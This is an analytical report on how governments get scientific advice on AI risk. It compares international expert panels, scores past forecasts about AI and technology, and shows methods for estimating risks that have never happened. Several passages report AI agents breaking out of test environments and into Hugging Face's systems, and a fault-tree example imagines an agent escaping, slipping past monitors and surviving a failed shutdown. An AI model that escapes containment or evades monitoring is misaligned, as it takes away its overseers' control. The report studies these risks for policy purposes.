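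|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A chair leads more than 30 writers; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an adviser | The UN General Assembly appoints 40 members | The European Commission appoints up to 60 members |
| What it can demand | Nothing | Nothing | A decision on any formal alert; it can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from developers |
| Main work by November 2026 | Two full editions, with shorter updates between them | A preliminary report and a brief on one incident | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic |

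Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has led the International AI Safety Report from the start. Staff at UK AISI and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the national nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a fuller one. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government can veto a sentence. The report makes no policy recommendations.

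Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The United States did not, although most of the leading AI developers are American. It is hard to find a law or decision that resulted directly from the report, but some people have used it to argue for new institutions. For example, Antonio Krüger, who runs the German research centre DFKI and sat on the report's advisory panel, wants Germany to set up its own AI safety institute, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*.

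**The UN panel** dates from a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and it covers only non-military AI. Governments began arguing about it as soon as the Assembly appointed the members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that China wants the panel to concentrate on building countries' abilities, while Ukraine worries about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia nominated.

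The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments discussed it in Geneva. Like the International AI Safety Report, the preliminary report warned governments about the evidence dilemma (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). A full report is due in 2027.

The panel's next publication was a brief on an incident that had happened about two months earlier. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announcement of the brief, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in the incident. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, nor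 does it treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries in November to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants them to use the panel's work. He was already urging governments to act on AI before the brief appeared, so the panel was not the only reason for his request. Countries are also free to refuse it.

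**The EU panel** has the most power, because the AI Act lets it start a formal process. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules. Suppose one of the 60 members finds evidence that a widely used model can hide its actions from the people monitoring it. At least 31 members would have to vote to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office then has two weeks to decide what to do, though it can pause this deadline by asking for more information.

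artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains the grounds for an alert. The panel must suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. After an alert the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures. It can also close the alert and do nothing.

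A member working on an official task can ask the Commission to get documents from a developer if a third of the panel, or 20 members, agree. The AI Office can refuse the request, and only that member and two colleagues may see the documents. Oddly, members earn fees for tasks the AI Office requests but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, which is the work officials are least likely to request.

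The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about AI models escaping control. The same day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called the existing rules adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them.

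After that meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the companies had to explain, including every case in which a model broke containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The document does not mention any qualified alert. An alert would have added little, because the Commission already knew about the incidents from the news. The panel's power to issue alerts will matter more if it notices a danger that officials have missed.

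*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several campaign groups ask the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

### Can governments trust the experts?

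People who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that build them, or used to. The three bodies handle this differently. The International AI Safety Report lets companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, comment on drafts but leaves the decisions to its writers. The EU bars panel members from working for a developer or having a developer contract that could affect their independence, and publishes their declarations of interest. Some cases still require judgement, such as an expert whose organisation tests models for a developer.

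Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had published no declarations of interest by July. The panel's report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of the funding. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They recommend individual declarations, as at the European Medicines Agency, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. They also feared that states might filter the panel's findings, as governments do when they approve the main climate summaries line by line. The panel has since stated that its findings need no UN approval, which addresses much of that concern.

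A report that 40 people have to accept can also obscure a warning from the few who turn out to be right. In 2007 the UN's climate panel projected that seas would rise 18–59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out faster ice flow because scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. The text made this clear, but anyone who read only the numbers would have missed it. Tucker and colleagues complain that the AI panel's report similarly plays down disagreement, noting only that "no member endorses every point".

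One remedy is to publish the spread of opinion, as a Delphi study can. Another, found in the EU's rules, is to let three panel members ask for a hearing and to require the panel to publish the conclusions. The chair decides whether to pass on the request, and a minority still can't issue an alert.

Slow publication is easier to fix. Two months after the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Claude Mythos Preview did far better at hacking than the models that edition could have covered. The report had already begun to include shorter updates between editions, such as one in November 2025, and the UN panel's briefs serve the same purpose. Two months is quick for 40 scientists to produce a brief, but a developer may have released another model by then.

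Experts may also exaggerate the dangers they study, since alarm brings attention and money to their field. This objection is weak against Berg and Adamala, who gave up work of their own, but stronger for AI, where many of those giving warnings have built careers on the subject. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN report's emphasis on catastrophic risks matches the research interests of some prominent panel members, and they ask the panel to explain how it chose its priorities. Bengio and colleagues tried a partial remedy by using outside forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

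It can also be hard to separate advice from campaigning. The UN panel's reports are supposed to be "non-prescriptive", but its co-chair, Bengio, told the Security Council in September that governments should license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Scientists are entitled to political views, but a government that dislikes licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the panel's findings too.

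Bengio also sits on the EU panel. At least ten of the 60 members listed by the European Commission helped to write, advise on or review the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of them, and he also co-led the study by Qiao and colleagues, whose contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people are qualified, but if all three bodies gave the same warning, a minister should count it as fewer than three separate opinions.

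## How accurate have early warnings about technology been?

Governments can rarely say how often warnings about new technology have come true, because they seldom word forecasts in a way that can be scored later, and seldom go back to check. Existing studies suggest that experts do well on questions about the next few months and are often right about which technologies will matter. On AI, they have mostly expected advances to come later than they did, sometimes by years.

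### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. In a 2019 tournament on AI research, users of the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.146 on the questions with known answers, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020).

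The score for a single forecast means little, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, an analyst can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events they rate as 10% likely will happen.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose 21 of 70 new technologies cause serious harm. A forecaster who gives all 70 a 30% chance of causing harm is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help a regulator choose which ones to inspect. A second forecaster gives 20 of them an 80% chance, and 16 of those cause harm. She gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and five of those do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average Brier score is 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the first forecaster (lower is better).

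An analyst can score a warning this way only if it gives a definite event, a deadline and a probability. Most horizon scans give none of these. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that the clear-cut questions in forecasting tournaments don't resemble the messy ones officials face, so a good tournament record may not predict accuracy in government.

### Conservation, weapons and intelligence

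In 2009 William Sutherland's group chose 15 emerging issues for its first worldwide scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife. Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues traced what had happened to each. Microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensors for monitoring the environment were among those that had developed most. Few people outside marine science had heard of microplastics in 2009, but by 2018 the United States and Britain had banned plastic microbeads in some cosmetics. Other issues developed much less, such as the possibility that melting ice would set off more volcanic eruptions at high latitudes.

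The group had never put probabilities on its issues, so the review could not calculate a Brier score for it. Many of the reviewers were also assessing their own earlier work. The result is still encouraging, because a list of 15 issues that includes microplastics is worth an official's time even if several of the others become less important.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They asked experts to judge from public sources how well each forecast had turned out. In 2018 they reported that overall accuracy was quite high for predictions made 20 to 30 years ahead. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapons. Published forecasts that researchers could later find and judge may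 have been better than average, so the result probably overstates how accurate military futurists were as a group.

The strongest evidence comes from David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who compared 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian government intelligence unit with what happened. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their judgements, which is unusual. In 2014 Mandel and Barnes reported that the forecasts' calibration was very good, and that the analysts were also good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. Most of the errors came from underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. For example, events that analysts gave a 75% chance tended to happen more than 75% of the time.

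However, these analysts were forecasting politics and conflict, usually over months rather than decades. They knew their countries well and soon learned whether they had been right. People who forecast the effects of a new technology can check fewer of their forecasts and must wait longer to do so.

### Britain's forecasts of AI hacking

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published three rounds of forecasts about AI. The forecasts use British intelligence's standard terms for ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

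The NCSC published its first round of forecasts, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024, and followed it with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. In autumn 2026 it extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and in its annual review. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) quotes the main predictions from that review.

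| Date | Prediction | Deadline | Wording | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | Two years | Almost certain | Serious incidents rose, then fell; AI's share is unknown |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI | Before 2025 | Unlikely | Apparently right that they wouldn't |
| May 2025 | The most significant change will be AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws | 2027 | Highly likely | Looks right |
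| May 2025 | Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | 2027 | Unlikely | Models have managed it in simulations |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences don't improve | 2027 | Realistic possibility | Open |
| Autumn 2026 | AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | 2028 | Highly likely | Open |
| Autumn 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in hacking | 2028 | Highly likely | Open |

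The agency was most confident about the first prediction, which is also one of the hardest to score. Parliament's research office, POST, notes that the agency counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in its 2025 review. Jarnecki (2025) reports in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* that this was up from 89 a year earlier, and that the more serious "highly significant" incidents rose by 50%. Constantin reports that the count was only 80 in the following year.

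These figures do not establish that attacks became rarer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports that in April 2026 the agency's head, Richard Horne, described the number of incidents as "fairly steady", so the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents. None of the figures separates attacks that used AI from the rest. The 2024 assessment proposed treating a rise in the volume and complexity of attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can increase for many other reasons, so this test could confirm the forecast even if AI had made no difference.

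The agency was right that attackers would mostly improve on existing methods. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The forecast about software flaws also looks correct, well before its deadline. Horne said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A few days earlier, governments and companies were rushing to repair two critical flaws, discovered with AI's help, in a programming language vital to 70% of the world's websites (Burrows, 2026, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*).

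The agency was less accurate about how much of an attack AI could carry out. In January 2024 it expected that over the next two years AI would give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for 80–90% of the work, including lateral movement, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

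People still made the main decisions in that campaign, so it doesn't contradict the May 2025 forecast that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. AI models also reached real companies' systems during tests in summer 2026, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. On 1 December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had not planted a flaw. The forecast would fail only if a criminal or a state used such an ability against a defended target. Its end date, "to 2027", could also mean the start or the end of that year, and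 the difference matters at the current speed of AI development.

Both early assessments said that new developments could make them outdated. The first assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and noted that a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and for exploiting unknown flaws. The second said, "Technical surprise is likely." That warning was honest and correct, but it gave a hospital or a water company little to act on.

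The 2028 forecasts will be easier to score. If "highly likely" means 85%, the prediction of a ransomware attack on infrastructure will score about 0.02 if the attack happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. So far there is more evidence of AI's ability to hack than of actual attacks. Martin reports that in November 2026 officials had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Five months earlier, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned that AI would transform hacking within months.

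### Experts and superforecasters on AI

Private researchers have tested AI forecasts more rigorously than governments have. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They included specialists and superforecasters, who have a record of consistently beating others in forecasting contests. The organisers' analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

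The table shows the average probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

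If the last row were a single yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters would score 0.95 and the specialists 0.84 (lower is better). Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%.

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. General caution about new technology therefore doesn't explain the forecasters' errors. Perhaps they underestimated how much faster software can improve than factories can be built, which would fit the difference that Kott and Perconti found.

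Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual could not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A government can't rely on the no-change rule for early warning because, although it is right in most years, it fails when a new threat emerges. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy substantially, but the median still did not clearly beat the rule that trends would continue.

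Other studies found similar errors on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, ran from 2021 to 2023. Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The specialists' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

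The most worrying forecasting error concerned biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey that asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median answer was after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to such a team and found that existing models already matched it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies OpenAI's o3 as one model that had reached this level within months of the survey. The median specialist had also estimated that this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. That estimate is much harder to check because there are no past cases to compare it with.

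A 2025 trial that measured how much AI helps people in a laboratory, rather than how it scores on a test, gave a more reassuring result. The research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt the steps of making a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, which was not a significant difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Specialists seem to be better at predicting what AI can do in a test, and superforecasters at predicting how much difference it makes outside one, though two studies are limited evidence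 for this.

A more recent example shows how a forecast can score well and still mislead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, 277 experts took part in this round of the survey (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

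If an event happens in the first year, a forecast of 60% by 2040 gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). But if the experts had spread that 60% evenly over the 15 years, they would have given the first year only 4%, which scores 0.92. The second score matters more to an official deciding when to prepare, because it takes timing into account.

Forecasters have begun to raise their estimates of AI's importance. In spring 2026 the panel's organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

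### Threats that nobody listed

All these studies start from existing forecasts, so they can identify false alarms much more easily than missed threats. If a scan lists 15 issues and five become important, its organisers can report that a third of their choices were good. If 50 important issues emerged over the same decade, the scan caught only a tenth of them, but nobody can calculate that share because no complete list of important issues exists.

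Researchers can get some idea of what scanners missed by taking events that came as surprises and checking whether earlier warnings had covered them. British officials, for instance, added "digital resilience failure" to the national register only after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. This method is biased towards finding misses, since people remember an event as a surprise partly because no one had predicted it. It would be fairer to choose the decade's most important developments first and then check which ones the scanners had listed.

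Scan organisers could also keep the issues they rejected and review them later alongside the ones they chose. If the rejected issues turned out to matter as often as the chosen ones, the scoring and discussion would have added nothing. The review would miss issues that no participant had suggested, but it would take little extra work.

### Was Y2K a false alarm?

A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. In the 1990s many computer programs still stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer had warned about this in print in 1971, but most governments and companies took the problem seriously only in the later 1990s. They then spent $300 billion worldwide, by a common estimate, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

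Many of the engineers who did the work think it succeeded. They found and repaired real faults in testing, and some of the systems they missed failed. In Sheffield, for example, a hospital computer got mothers' ages wrong, and 154 pregnant women received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results.

Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin think much of the spending was unnecessary. Countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared later and spent far less, yet had few problems. So did many small firms and schools that had done almost nothing. On this view, most organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

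The comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of those countries depended less on old software and all of them benefited when large software companies repaired their products. But it still counts against the predictions of general collapse, since places with many unrepaired systems did not collapse. The warning was probably right about the fault but too pessimistic about its effects, and some of the later spending probably achieved little. The useful evidence comes from the faults that engineers found beforehand and the systems that nobody fixed, because the quiet New Year alone can't show whether the warning was right.

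The British hacking forecasts will raise the same difficulty. Martin reports that the government is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure. If that works, the ransomware attack predicted for 2028 may never happen. The May 2025 assessment partly avoided the problem by saying that critical systems might become more vulnerable if defences lagged or stayed the same. If defences improve, reviewers can't score that forecast, but they won't mistake it for an error. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues collected separate probabilities for action and inaction. If official forecasters did the same, reviewers could score the forecast that matched what people did.

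## Can the chance of something that has never happened be estimated?

Analysts can roughly estimate the chance of an unprecedented threat, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, or at least put an upper limit on it. The answer usually depends on an assumption they can't test. Reviewers may also never be able to score the forecast, as they can a ransomware forecast once its deadline has passed.

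### What a clean record proves

Surgeons face a simple version of the problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. Suppose each operation has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, whatever happened in the others. The chance of *n* operations in a row without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as implausible:

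(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and say it works for *n* above 30.

AI became a field of research at a workshop in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without causing a catastrophe. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/70, or about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be about 35%. The true chance could be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000, the floor that British officials once set for their risk register, would take 300,000 years without a catastrophe, roughly as long as our species has existed.

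NASA's managers drew too strong a conclusion from a much shorter record. By January 1986, space shuttles had flown 24 times without one being lost. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers thought 1 in 100 was more realistic. Twenty-four flights without a loss were only enough to rule out a chance higher than about 12%. On the 25th flight, *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or 1.5%.

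A lack of recorded failures also means little if nobody looked hard for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when medical reviewers read that a drug had no serious side effects, they should ask how thoroughly researchers searched for them, in how many patients and for how long. The public databases of AI incidents depend mainly on press reports, so the absence of a type of failure from them is weak evidence that it has never happened.

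The rule can exaggerate a danger too. Drug companies use it to label the frequency of side effects that doctors first report after a drug goes on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this figure may be higher than the true rate. If 300 people took the drug in trials and none had the side effect, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 100, even if the true rate is one in a million.

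### Choosing what to count

Officials often want a best guess as well as a limit. In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for this, the rule of succession. He started by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the record. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, its chance in the next trial is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

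If an event has not happened in n years, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its chance of happening in the next year as 1/(n + 2). After seventy years without the event, the estimate is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

Other starting assumptions that statisticians consider equally neutral give different answers. One common choice, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, cuts the 1.4% to 0.7%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends starting from what people actually know about the event. It also warns that using a cautious upper limit in later calculations can backfire, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". The blog post *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* reports that Raymond Freeman, writing for engineers who assess industrial accidents, found 13 ways to estimate the yearly frequency of an event that has never happened.

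The choice of comparison class, meaning the set of past trials to count, usually matters more than the formula. Laplace's rule gives these chances of a first AI catastrophe in the next year:

| What counts as a trial | Clean trials so far | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| A year since AI research began | 70 | 1.4% |
| A year since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 17% |
| The release of a frontier model (assuming 100 so far and 40 next year) | 100 | 28% |

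There is no mathematical way to choose the right row. The computers of 1956 could not have caused a catastrophe, so most of the 70 years are irrelevant. The years since ChatGPT are a better comparison, but they are still weak evidence because the models of 2023 were so much weaker than today's. If the class is "powerful new technologies" and the harm is a million deaths, the number of past cases is above zero, because cars have killed many millions of people. Anyone who wants a high or low estimate can probably find a class that produces it.

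Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and pointed out that people who understand why it rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. Knowledge of what would cause an event is often better evidence of its probability than the number of days that have passed without it.

### Estimating an accident step by step

Engineers who know how an accident could happen can estimate the probability of each failure that would contribute to it, then combine them. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed a method for doing this, the fault tree, in the early 1960s while studying how an American nuclear missile might launch by mistake. An analyst puts the accident at the top of a diagram and works down to the failures that could cause it. If the accident requires several failures together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one failure would be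 enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which slightly overstates the total because two failures could happen at once.

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent that could do serious damage if it reached outside computers. Three things would have to go wrong (the figures are invented):

1. The agent breaks out of its test environment, which has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a given year.
2. The monitors fail to notice in time, which happens in 1 escape in 20.
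3. The emergency shutdown fails, which happens 1 time in 50.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The full accident has never happened, but near misses provide evidence about how likely the individual steps are. If the company has staged 100 escapes and its monitors missed five, the figure of 1 in 20 has some basis.

The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, or if each later figure already assumes that the earlier failures have happened. Suppose one escape in five results from a faulty network update that also disables the monitors and the shutdown command. The yearly chance is then at least 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 50, which is 200 times the first estimate. In 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima nuclear plant off from the power grid. The plant had many emergency generators, but the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all of them.

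Cautious figures can also overstate the risk. If no step has ever failed, an analyst might use the rule of three for each one and multiply the results. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this compounds the pessimism, because it assumes that every step's chance of failure is close to its highest plausible value.

A fault tree also includes only the routes somebody thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small failures in complicated, tightly connected systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on Perrow's work and maps how six kinds of AI catastrophe could unfold. One map runs from a model that can help with biological weapons to the release of a germ and then to mass casualties. Chin uses the maps to find places to intervene and doesn't put probabilities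 on them. Finding those places is probably the best use for the maps at present, since most of the probabilities would be guesses.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose a scientific report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

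P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The first part of the formula comes to just under one in a billion. The second comes to one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

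Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

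The main example is the safety reviews of particle colliders. Some people feared that the collider on Long Island might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. From the natural rate of these collisions, they calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the physicists' upper limit on the risk.

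Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might produce a black hole. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each needed only if the ones before it failed. First, several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, a stable, uncharged black hole would grow either too slowly to matter or so fast that others like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

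Ord and colleagues praised this design because a mistake in one argument doesn't invalidate the others, but they still wanted more work before the collider started. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the whole safety case was flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster if the case was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had shown that it was.

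Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, though Mangano later spoke of one below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No one can be that sure they made no mistake, so the number is almost useless for estimating the total risk.

A serious weakness of the formula is that P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is usually a guess. It may be very low, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example falls to about two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate, but they can fairly reply that anyone who relies on a very low value should have a reason for it. The practical lesson for a government is to ask for a second argument from people who did not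 work on the first, because checking the same calculation to more decimal places won't help.

### Can survivors trust their own history?

If the Large Hadron Collider had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record misleading for any disaster that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past events that would have prevented people from existing to observe them.

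In one example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets with these odds, 500 would have no eruption in a million years. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their records, although the true chance is 50%, 5.5 times as high.

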